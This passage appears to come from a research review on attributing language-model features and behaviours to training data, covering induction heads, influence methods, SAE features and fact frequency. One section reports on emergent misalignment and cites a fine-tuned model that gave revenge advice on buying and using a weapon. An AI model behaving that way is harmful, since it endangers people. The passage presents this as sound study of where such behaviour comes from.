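The top tenth of the samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of them look like junk. One is an XML file of colour settings, where each key, such as "ANSIBrightBlueColor", is followed by a long block of nearly identical encoded data. Others contain LaTeX, PHP code, rows from a database, or a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

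The gradient of a simplified head helps to explain this. Let $\alpha_{tj}$ be the share of attention that the token at position $t$ pays to the token at position $j$, and let $j^*$ be the position that it should attend to. The change in the query matrix $\mathbf{W}_Q$ that raises $\log\alpha_{tj^*}$ fastest is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{W}_Q}\log\alpha_{tj^*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathbf{W}_K\Big(\mathbf{x}_{j^*}-\sum_j \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{x}_j\Big)\,\mathbf{x}_t^{\top}$$

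where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the model's representation of token $j$, $\mathbf{W}_K$ is the key matrix and $d$ is the size of the head's query vectors. The expression in brackets is the difference between the right token and the average of what the head attends to now. A training sample scores highly if a similar change would lower the loss on it. In a settings file that repeats a block dozens of times, the model can predict most tokens by looking back at the previous block, so most of the file pushes the weights in this direction.

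The same text seems to support all the induction heads in a model. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top samples for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for the others, but much less with those for other kinds of head. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the samples selected for one induction head, the strength of the others also changed. MDA therefore traces a type of computation more than a particular head.

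In larger models, a computation can move from one head to others. In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head lost 0.26 of its score while other heads became stronger. A researcher who followed only the weakened head might conclude that the model had lost the ability to copy, even though other heads were now doing the copying.

### Synthetic repetition

If induction heads depend on repeated structure, text with that structure and no meaning should strengthen them too. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asking it to describe their patterns. It found about 900 distinct ones. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs to generate new text from each pattern, and Chen and colleagues inserted this text into the training of all four models:

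| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Induction score without them | Induction score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The scores were measured at the end of the training interval, so the gains show that the heads had developed faster by that point, not that they ended up stronger. The number of inserted samples also varied, so the gains are hard to compare between models. Loss on ordinary text and recall of facts stayed about the same.

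Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples raised its score by only 2.6%, less than patterns from the smallest model did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same structures drive induction heads at every size. If so, a researcher could use a small model to find useful text for a larger one. However, a single comparison is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the difference may instead have arisen because DeepSeek-V3 described the smallest model's patterns better.

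In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than real high-scoring ones in amounts of up to 50,000, but real samples worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the synthetic patterns had run out of variety by then.

These results suggest that a statistical description of the corpus may explain induction heads better than a ranked list of samples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) link the emergence of these heads to how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur (bigram statistics). Anyone with a published corpus could count these pairs without calculating a gradient. Bigram statistics are probably not the full explanation, because the control samples with the same repeated pairs had less effect than the samples chosen with MDA.

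Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) use susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the mix of training text, for example towards computer code. Chen and colleagues describe this work as mainly observational. It can link a pattern in the data to an attention head, but showing causation would also require changing the data and retraining.

### Speed or existence?

Chen and colleagues call the selected samples necessary for the heads to develop and sufficient to drive that development. "Necessary" is an overstatement, since the heads ended up about as strong without those samples.

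Further tests on the smallest model suggest that the samples affected how fast the heads formed more than the outcome. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed suddenly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring samples from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked too. They propose that the effect of ordinary training accumulates until it crosses a threshold, and that repetitive text makes this happen sooner.

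In one test, the heads kept developing even with a random 95% of the samples masked. This shows that the heads can develop on far less data, but not that they can develop without repetitive text. Because the masking was random, the remaining samples, about 51 of the 1,024 in each training step, should have contained the usual proportion of highly repetitive ones.

To find out whether repetition causes the heads to form, researchers would have to remove nearly all repetition from the training data and see if any heads still form. Deleting the top tenth of samples leaves at least half of the total positive influence. The rest would be hard to remove without changing the text in many other ways, because ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases.

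MDA can also miss sources that act through another part of the circuit. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so text that helps the previous-token head form also helps the induction head. MDA counts only the direct effect on the parameters of the unit it scores. Chen and colleagues considered summing influence along the whole path, but thought this would introduce too much noise. For a circuit with many components, combining the sources found for each part may not give the sources of the whole circuit.

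The retraining runs also give evidence about what induction heads do. Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads cause in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues measured this as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. In-context learning improved when they strengthened the heads and got worse when they suppressed them. They call this direct causal evidence but acknowledge possible hidden confounders. Changing the training text alters every component of the model at once, so repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through components other than induction heads.

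### Larger models and SAE features

Chen and colleagues also scored training text for induction heads in two OLMo 2 models. This took 80 GPU-hours for the 1-billion-parameter model and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the method is practical at that size, but retraining is not. Chen and colleagues only inspected the top samples.

For the smaller OLMo 2 model, these included an alphabetical list of words from "embassies" to "embolism" and a list of numbered television episodes. For the larger one, they included misspelled search phrases about magnesium tablets and a table of monthly figures. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from more abstract repetition, in which the structure repeats but the words change. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of examples. The OLMo 2 models were also trained on a different corpus from Pythia's, so the difference may come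 from the data rather than model size.

The results for SAE features are weaker still. Chen and colleagues show top samples for two features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. One feature responds to LaTeX, and its top samples contain LaTeX. The other seems to respond to line breaks, and its top samples contain many of them. Ranking text by how strongly it activates each feature would probably have found similar samples. Only retraining could show whether the samples helped the features to form.

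The choice of parameters is also a problem. For an SAE feature, Chen and colleagues' framework uses the SAE's own encoder and decoder weights, which are not part of the language model. The model's loss on a document depends on those weights only if someone feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. An influence score for them would estimate how the document might change the SAE, but the aim is to find out how it changed the model.

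### Directions and unwanted behaviours

A practical reason for developers to trace features is to find the data behind a behaviour they didn't intend. Ai2 cites work on Olmo by Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an example of outsiders finding such behaviours in an open model. However, discovering a behaviour often requires only the model's weights, and finding its source in the data is a separate task.

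Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a behaviour through a direction in the model's activations. They replace the answer in the influence formula with

$$f_{\mathbf{v}}(x) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x)$$

where $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the model's activation vector on a test prompt $x$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for the behaviour. The direction can come from an SAE or from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The gradients are those of the language model's own parameters, so this avoids the problem with the SAE's weights.

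They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and flawed mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", retrained the models on different parts of each ranking, and had another language model score the retrained models for evil from 0 to 100.

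Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models much less evil. Training only on the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For the insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and around ten times higher with the selected examples. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, using about the same amount of compute.

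Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model about revenge, and it replied with advice on buying and using a weapon that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This may be because an ordinary influence score depends on every word of the answer, including incidental ones, whereas Concept Influence scores the direction for the behaviour and so concentrates on that behaviour.

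Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut called Vector Filter, which leaves out gradients and ranks training examples by how strongly they activate the direction. This resembles how researchers find top-activating examples to label a feature, except that the text comes from the training data. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence.

The shortcut worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions, but sometimes failed on the mathematics mistakes. Training on wrong calculations can make a model more evil even though the calculations don't look evil. Top-activating examples may therefore be good candidates for a behaviour's source when the source resembles the behaviour, but are a poor guide otherwise.

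The shortcut, Vector Filter, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, a few percent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

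These experiments trace how fine-tuning made the models use a direction more, but not how the direction formed. Vector Filter, for example, uses a direction that exists in the model before fine-tuning. That direction would have come from pretraining text, which outsiders can't search in the case of Qwen or Llama because the developers haven't published it.

### Refusal as a sum of features

A behaviour may also depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. They selected 75 of the 12,288 features in an SAE, choosing those whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then used regression to predict refusal from these features:

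$$\mathbf{w} = (\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

Each row of $\mathbf{X}$ contains the feature activations for one prompt, and $\mathbf{y}$ contains the log-probability that the model replies "I can't". The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Features with positive weights in $\mathbf{w}$ predict refusal, and those with negative weights predict compliance.

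To trace the effect of training data, they took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. After each step, they measured the changes in $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ and calculated how the weights would change. This separates a pair's effect on what the model represents from its effect on how readily the model refuses given the same representation.

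Some pairs had effects well beyond their subject. One pair trained the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal. But it also pushed a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright permission requests towards compliance.

The regression is only a rough model of the behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. Its margin over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. In most of the experiments, the feature with the largest positive weight was associated with compliance rather than refusal, which Habibi and colleagues attribute to how the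 regression balances its weights. The method may therefore trace a training pair to a change in the regression that doesn't occur in the model.

Habibi and colleagues also removed pairs whose strongest effects seemed unrelated to their content, and fine-tuned again. When human raters reviewed the flagged pairs first, accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%. Automatic removal raised it only to 80.0%. The original model scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning. They used one random seed and did not test removing the same number of random pairs, so the improvement may come from a smaller or differently balanced dataset rather than from the choice of pairs.

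### Splitting a prediction across the training run

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide up what happened during training instead of estimating the effect of a change in the data. Every training step changes every parameter a little, and each change is a sum of contributions from the training examples. The final model's output can therefore be written as

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\psi(s,i,k,x) - R(x)$$

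where $\psi(s,i,k,x)$ is the contribution of training example $k$ through parameter $i$ at step $s$, and $R(x)$ is the effect of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Suppose that an example lowers one weight by 0.002 at step 40, and the output changes by 5 for each unit of that weight. The contribution is then $0.002 \times 5 = 0.01$, which the formula subtracts from the output.

Summing over all parameters gives a score for each example, and summing over all examples gives a score for each parameter. The decomposition also works for activations inside the model, so in principle a researcher could list the examples, parameters and steps that built up a feature's response to a prompt. For three small networks, the sum reproduced every classification.

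Eichin and colleagues used it to study a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The model had memorised its training examples by about step 800 but learned to solve new ones only by step 1,939. The scores suggested that its middle layers had developed a general method and that the outer layers then adapted to it. To test this, they copied two of the trained middle layers into a new model with otherwise random weights. The new model generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation stage.

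That experiment confirms a claim about layers, not training examples. When Eichin and colleagues used the scores to predict the effect of training on different subsets of images, the scores predicted it poorly. They did about as well as TracIn, an older gradient method, and slightly worse than another, TRAK, and neither of those did well. Eichin and colleagues state that ExPLAIND is not designed for causal explanations, and they leave circuits to future work.

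An exact sum can still be a bad guide to causes because training steps depend on each other. If a researcher deletes an example from step 40, the model reaches step 41 with different weights, which changes the effect of every later example. Subtracting the deleted example's own contribution ignores these changes. Other examples may also make up for the missing one, as seems to happen with induction heads.

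The full list of contributions is also enormous, since it has an entry for every combination of step, parameter and example. For EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues used 37 checkpoints and a sample of similar text instead of the original training batches. They found that learning happened mostly in the MLP layers at first, and that attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps. The results show when different parts of the model learned, but they cannot identify which documents those parts learned from.

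### Models built to be traceable

Another option is to train a model whose parts are easier to trace from the start. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe an architecture called PRISM. Some of the team work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. An ordinary language model turns its last activation vector directly into scores for the next token. PRISM first compares this vector with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, and keeps the few that match best. The token scores are then

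$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{r} + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} a_i\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p}_i$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is how closely it matches, $\mathbf{W}$ converts vectors to token scores and $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. During training, an extra term in the loss pulls each prototype towards the representation of a real token in the current batch. Each prototype therefore stays close to a group of similar training passages, which a user can look up.

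Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. On standard tests, these models matched or beat ordinary models of the same size, or came within 2.5 percentage points on average. Each training token activates only a few prototypes, so the researchers can store a short record of each token and reuse it for every question. On a model with 124 million parameters, this made calculating influence scores 470 times faster than with EK-FAC.

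PRISM is impressively fast, but the evidence for its accuracy is indirect. Ley and colleagues compared its rankings with those from EK-FAC and found substantial overlap. However, they describe EK-FAC as a reference point rather than ground truth, and they did not test the rankings by retraining the model without the highest-ranked text.

PRISM also makes only the last stage of the model traceable. The layers below the prototypes are ordinary transformer layers, and most circuits, including induction heads, form there. A user can see which prototype raised the probability of a word and which training passages are close to it, but not which documents trained the earlier layers to activate that prototype. Ley and colleagues suggest adding prototypes to the middle layers.

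Existing open models would gain less from this design. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary model they had already trained, its predictions stayed about as good, but the prototypes were only weakly connected to real training passages. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to train the model with prototypes from the beginning.

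## Does the frequency of a fact in the corpus shape how the model represents it?

Researchers can also link a model to statistical patterns in its corpus as a whole, without scoring individual documents. They count how often the terms of a fact occur together in the pretraining data, measure some property of the model for the same fact, and calculate how strongly the two are correlated across many facts. A search index such as infini-gram makes the counting fast, but researchers still have to define "together". "France" and "Paris" may count as a pair if they are within five words of each other, in the same document, or in the same training sequence, and each definition gives a different number.

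### Arithmetic and rare facts

Early studies compared the counts with a model's answers rather than with anything inside it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile and gave arithmetic questions to three EleutherAI models that had trained on it. They then compared accuracy on the most and least frequent numbers:

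$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent }10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent }10\%)$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap $\Delta$ of 77.6 percentage points. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked the problems by how often the first number occurred within five words of the correct answer.

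GPT-J's accuracy when multiplying by 23 and by 24 differed by more than 20 points, though a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either. Razeghi and colleagues therefore question how much such models reason. However, the most frequent numbers are probably small ones like 2 and round ones like 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Some of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers may therefore come from difficulty instead of frequency. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number.

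In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues took questions from several quizzes and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers report both correlational and causal evidence for this. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

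### One linear map for a whole relation

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) examines how language models internally represent relations such as "the currency of a country" and "the chief executive of a company". Each relation has many subject-object pairs, such as Japan and the yen for currency.

When a model completes "The capital of France is", a middle layer holds an activation vector $\mathbf{s}$ for the subject, France. The later layers turn it into a vector $\mathbf{o}$, from which the model predicts the object, Paris. This computation, $F$, is complicated, but for some relations a single matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and a single vector $\mathbf{b}$ approximate it for every subject:

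$$\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}) \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Evan Hernandez and colleagues called this approximation a linear relational embedding (LRE). To find $\mathbf{W}$, they measured how $\mathbf{o}$ changes when $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly for a few example subjects, and averaged the results. If an LRE works well, the model represents the relation in a simple, consistent form.

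There are two main tests of an LRE. Faithfulness is how often the approximation predicts the same word as the full model. Causality is how often it can be used to change the model's answer. To change "Paris" to "Tokyo", a researcher calculates the edit

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{W}^{-1}(\mathbf{o}_{\text{Tokyo}} - \mathbf{o}_{\text{Paris}})$$

using an approximate inverse of $\mathbf{W}$, adds it to the activation vector for France, and lets the model continue. The causality score is the share of these edits that succeed. It measures the effect of an activation on an answer, so a high score is not evidence that any training text caused the representation.

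Merullo and colleagues chose LREs over sparse autoencoder features partly because it wasn't clear that they could find the same features in different checkpoints and models.

### The co-occurrence threshold

They tested GPT-J and two early OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they rebuilt the training batches from Dolma and counted a pair each time both terms appeared in the same sequence. Searching 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. They could not rebuild GPT-J's batches, so they counted pairs across the whole Pile instead.

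Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59). Above a certain count, the average causality score was higher than 0.9:

| Model | Corpus | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | The Pile | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | 4,447 |

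Merullo and colleagues repeated the measurement at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Even at the first checkpoint, relations that had passed the threshold had high causality scores. That checkpoint comes after about 2% of the data, so a relation spread evenly through the corpus would need nearly 100,000 co-occurrences per pair across the full corpus to pass OLMo 7B's threshold by then. This result rules out the explanation that counts and representations both rise only because training goes on, since frequent relations would then not be ahead of rare ones at the same checkpoint.

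The threshold is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so it doesn't show how often a single fact has to appear. An average of 2,000 could come from one very common pair and many rare ones. The reason the thresholds differ between models is also unclear. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, which suggests that size matters, but Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from three models. The comparison with GPT-J also involves a different corpus and counting method.

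A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the corpus, and the relation had a causality score of 44%. But given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. A low count therefore predicts a poor LRE better than it predicts a wrong answer. How the model recalls these facts is an open question.

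### Estimating counts from the model

If frequency shapes representations, it should be possible to estimate a term's frequency from how well the model represents its relation. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the faithfulness and causality measures, the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy. They trained it on 23 of 24 relations and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for each relation.

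The method predicted how often an object occurred in OLMo 7B's data to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, though that is a generous standard. Its typical error was a factor of about 8. Without the LRE measures, the typical error was a factor of 67, and the method did little better than guessing the average.

The harder test was to learn from one model and predict counts for another:

| Model tested | Count predicted | With LRE measures | Probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
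|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Object | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| OLMo 7B | Object | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-J | Subject and object together | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| OLMo 7B | Subject and object together | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The margins of error are 7 to 17 points, so only the first row shows a clear advantage. The method was also poor at estimating how often a subject and object co-occur, even though that count best predicted causality.

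Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the method estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. An outsider could use such estimates to learn roughly which subjects an open-weight model had trained on, but not to check whether it had trained on a particular fact. The method also needs at least one model with public training data to learn from.

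### Ten capitals and a confounder

Co-occurrence counts can correlate with a model's representations even if co-occurrence has no effect on them. Well-known countries appear in more text of every kind, and this exposure might give the model a clearer representation of them, which would make edits to that representation more successful. They are also mentioned more often with their capitals, so co-occurrence would predict edit success without causing it. General popularity would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both co-occurrence and edit success.

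The following counts are invented. "Edit success" is the share of edits that change the model's answer from this capital to another.

| Country and capital | Mentions of the country | Co-occurrences | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 96% |
| Japan, Tokyo | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 94% |
| Egypt, Cairo | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 84% |
| Peru, Lima | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 88% |
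| Zambia, Lusaka | 100,000 | 20,000 | 71% |
| Mongolia, Ulaanbaatar | 100,000 | 5,000 | 69% |
| Bhutan, Thimphu | 10,000 | 2,000 | 52% |
| Gabon, Libreville | 10,000 | 500 | 54% |
| Palau, Ngerulmud | 1,000 | 200 | 37% |
| Tuvalu, Funafuti | 1,000 | 50 | 35% |

Among countries mentioned equally often, co-occurrence makes no difference to edit success on average. In each of the five pairs of rows, such as France and Japan, the two countries have the same number of mentions, but the first has four times as many co-occurrences. Its edit success is 2 points higher in three pairs and lower by 4 and 2 points in the other two. The 0.97 correlation between edit success and the logarithm of the co-occurrence count is therefore not strong evidence that co-occurrence matters.

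Real data rarely contains such neat matches, so researchers usually calculate a partial correlation. This estimates how closely co-occurrence $C$ and edit success $E$ go together once popularity $P$ is held constant:

$$r_{CE\cdot P} = \frac{r_{CE} - r_{CP}\,r_{EP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CP}^2)(1-r_{EP}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{CE}$ is 0.97, $r_{CP}$ is 0.98 and $r_{EP}$ is 0.99. The product of the last two is 0.97, so the numerator is zero.

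This control has its own problems. Co-occurrence and popularity are so closely related in the table that there is little independent variation, and a real sample of ten countries would give a very uncertain answer. Mention counts are also an imperfect measure of popularity. For example, "Georgia" may refer to the country or the US state. Each sentence about France and Paris also adds a mention of France, so holding mentions constant may hide part of a real effect.

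Merullo and colleagues found that co-occurrence correlated more strongly with causality than the frequency of the subject or object alone, which gives some reason to think that popularity is not the whole explanation. But comparing correlations does not hold those frequencies constant. They also compared different relations, which differ in more than frequency. For example, currencies and constellations may differ in how regular the relation is or in how many tokens the answers take.

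Another approach is to compare different facts about the same thing. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) does this for 574 drugs, using the conditions each drug treats and the conditions that make it unsafe to take. Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts together mentioned 29.0% of the sampled treatment facts but only 15.9% of the sampled safety facts. Accuracy rose by 18.3 points on treatment facts and 5.0 points on safety facts between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both kinds of fact concern the same drugs, so a drug's popularity cannot explain the difference.

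This removes one confounder, but safety facts may still be harder for reasons other than coverage. Even for facts named on Wikipedia, the largest model answered 84.2% of the treatment questions correctly and 40.0% of the safety questions. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses near the top and bury its warnings in long lists.

A study of Olmo that Ai2 describes comes close to holding co-occurrence constant. The researchers stated the same fact in two directions by swapping the order of the names, which leaves the pair's co-occurrence count unchanged. Olmo was still more likely to accept the version that began with a common name and ended with a rare one. The difference largely disappeared when both names were common. The frequency of each name seems to matter in addition to the frequency of the pair.

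The most direct control is to change how often a fact appears in the corpus. According to Ai2, a team that included a researcher at the Korean institute KAIST did this by inserting new facts into Olmo's training.

### Drug names in Olmo 3

Many drugs that share an ending belong to the same class, such as the "-cillin" antibiotics. A model can therefore use the ending to answer questions about an unfamiliar drug. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, showed this with made-up drugs such as "dimicillin", which models often described as an antibiotic. They then tested how much Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model relied on the ending for 653 real drugs.

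For each drug, they replaced the stem, the ending or both with invented syllables and recorded the probability $p$ of the correct answer. The letters R and N stand for real and invented parts, with the stem first. The total effect of the real name has three components:

$$\underbrace{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(p_{NR}-p_{NN})}_{\text{ending}} + \underbrace{(p_{RN}-p_{NN})}_{\text{stem}} + \underbrace{(p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN})}_{\text{whole name}}$$

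Suppose the model gives the correct definition of amoxicillin a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.7 with an invented stem, 0.2 with an invented ending, and 0.1 with both. The real name therefore adds 0.8 in total. The ending alone adds 0.6, or three quarters of that, and the stem alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.1 comes from the whole name.

Mo and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the model chose a drug's definition from four options, and in the other it judged whether the drug was an effective treatment for a condition. They then sorted the drugs by the largest component:

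| What the answer depended on | Definition task | Treatment task |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 (59%) | 334 (51%) |
| Whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| Ending | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| Stem | 11 (2%) | 34 (5%) |
| No single component | 23 (4%) | 33 (5%) |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) interprets the first row as drugs the model showed no real sign of knowing. That interpretation is reasonable for the definition task, where the model favoured the correct definition for these drugs 23.8% of the time, about chance. It is less certain for the treatment task, because a model that accepts every name as a drug also shows no difference between real and invented ones. Meditron, a medical version of Qwen2.5, had 474 drugs in this row but treated them as real medications 91% of the time.

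Mo and colleagues counted how often each drug's name appears in Olmo 3's training corpus. The counts ranged from zero for 37 drugs to more than a million for 28. Leaving out the drugs in the first row, they found that the ending mattered less for more frequent drugs in the definition task, with a correlation of −0.21. In the treatment task, the correlation was −0.06 and not statistically significant. The share of the whole name rose slightly with frequency in both tasks, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.19.

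These correlations barely changed when the researchers controlled for the model's probability of answering correctly for the real name. This is evidence that the scores don't merely reflect how confidently the model recognises a drug. Mo and colleagues describe this as a control analysis, not a way of identifying causes.

Ai2 goes further and claims that the team showed where the shortcut "comes from". The evidence for that is thin, since frequency explains only a small part of the variation in just one of the two tasks. The counts also cover only each drug's own name. If a model has learned that "-cillin" means an antibiotic, it probably learned this from text about other drugs with that ending, which the count for a rare drug does not include. A better test would count how often each ending appears with its drug class.

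In the intermediate checkpoints, responses based on endings emerged early in training, before responses based on whole names. Frequency could explain this order, because an ending shared by twenty drugs appears more often than any one of their names. Mo and colleagues also copied activations from prompts with a real ending into prompts with an invented one. This had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, so the model seems to process the ending there.

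In November 2026, Ai2 cited this work as an example of open resources exposing "gaps in medical knowledge". But the test that found the gaps uses only a model's output probabilities, and Mo and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen2.5, whose training data is not public. They needed Olmo's data only to compare the gaps with the counts.

### Counts from a different corpus

When a model's training data is unavailable, researchers often count terms in Wikipedia or another public corpus instead. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested a related substitute, Wikipedia page views. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data and compared the counts with page views.

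The rank correlation averaged 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank everything in the same order. The sampling inflates this figure, because the sample contained only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type from a larger set. A measure that separated these two groups perfectly but ranked names at random within each would score 0.75. The correlation was 0.41 within the frequent group and 0.10 within the rare group. Page views can therefore distinguish famous names from obscure ones but are almost useless for ranking obscure names.

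*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with the probabilities that 22 models gave to names. This compares page views with the models rather than their training data, so it supports using page views as a rough measure of how familiar a name is to a model, but not as an estimate of how often the name appears in the training data.

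Counts from a substitute corpus can also mislead because developers build their corpora differently. One developer may remove duplicates while another repeats its best pages several times. A large share of academic papers raises the counts for chemical compounds more than those for footballers. These differences matter little if one count is thousands of times larger than the other, or if the substitute comes from similar sources and the researcher needs only a rough ranking. They matter much more for rare facts, where a few documents can change the ranking.

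Rayeed and colleagues used substitutes in their drug study and acknowledge that the link they found to training data is a correlation. They propose next counting the same facts in the public corpus of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested. Merullo and colleagues' threshold requires the most detailed data. To tell whether a relation had passed 1,998 co-occurrences by a given checkpoint, a researcher needs the model's own corpus and the order in which the model trained on it.

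## What can be learned by replaying or altering the training run?

Researchers can replay or alter a training run to learn how a model's representations formed, which a correlation between word counts and the finished model's representations doesn't show. To replay the run, they examine the saved checkpoints in order and look up the text that the model trained on in between. This can show when a feature formed. To find out whether a particular kind of text was responsible, they have to alter the run by training again on different text and comparing the results.

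### One number for a feature at every checkpoint

To find out when a feature emerged, a researcher has to recognise it at each checkpoint. If she trains a separate SAE on each one, every SAE will number its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 12 at step 1,000 may be unrelated to feature 12 at step 2,000. Matching features across the SAEs afterwards is unreliable, because SAEs trained with different random seeds find partly different features.

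A crosscoder solves the numbering problem by handling all the checkpoints in one SAE. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, originally to link features across the layers of a model. For a given token, let $\mathbf{x}^t$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines the vectors from all the checkpoints into one list of feature activities $f_i$, then rebuilds each vector separately:

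$$f_i = \sigma\Big(c_i + \sum_t \mathbf{e}_i^{t}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{t}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{t} = \mathbf{b}^{t} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{t}$$

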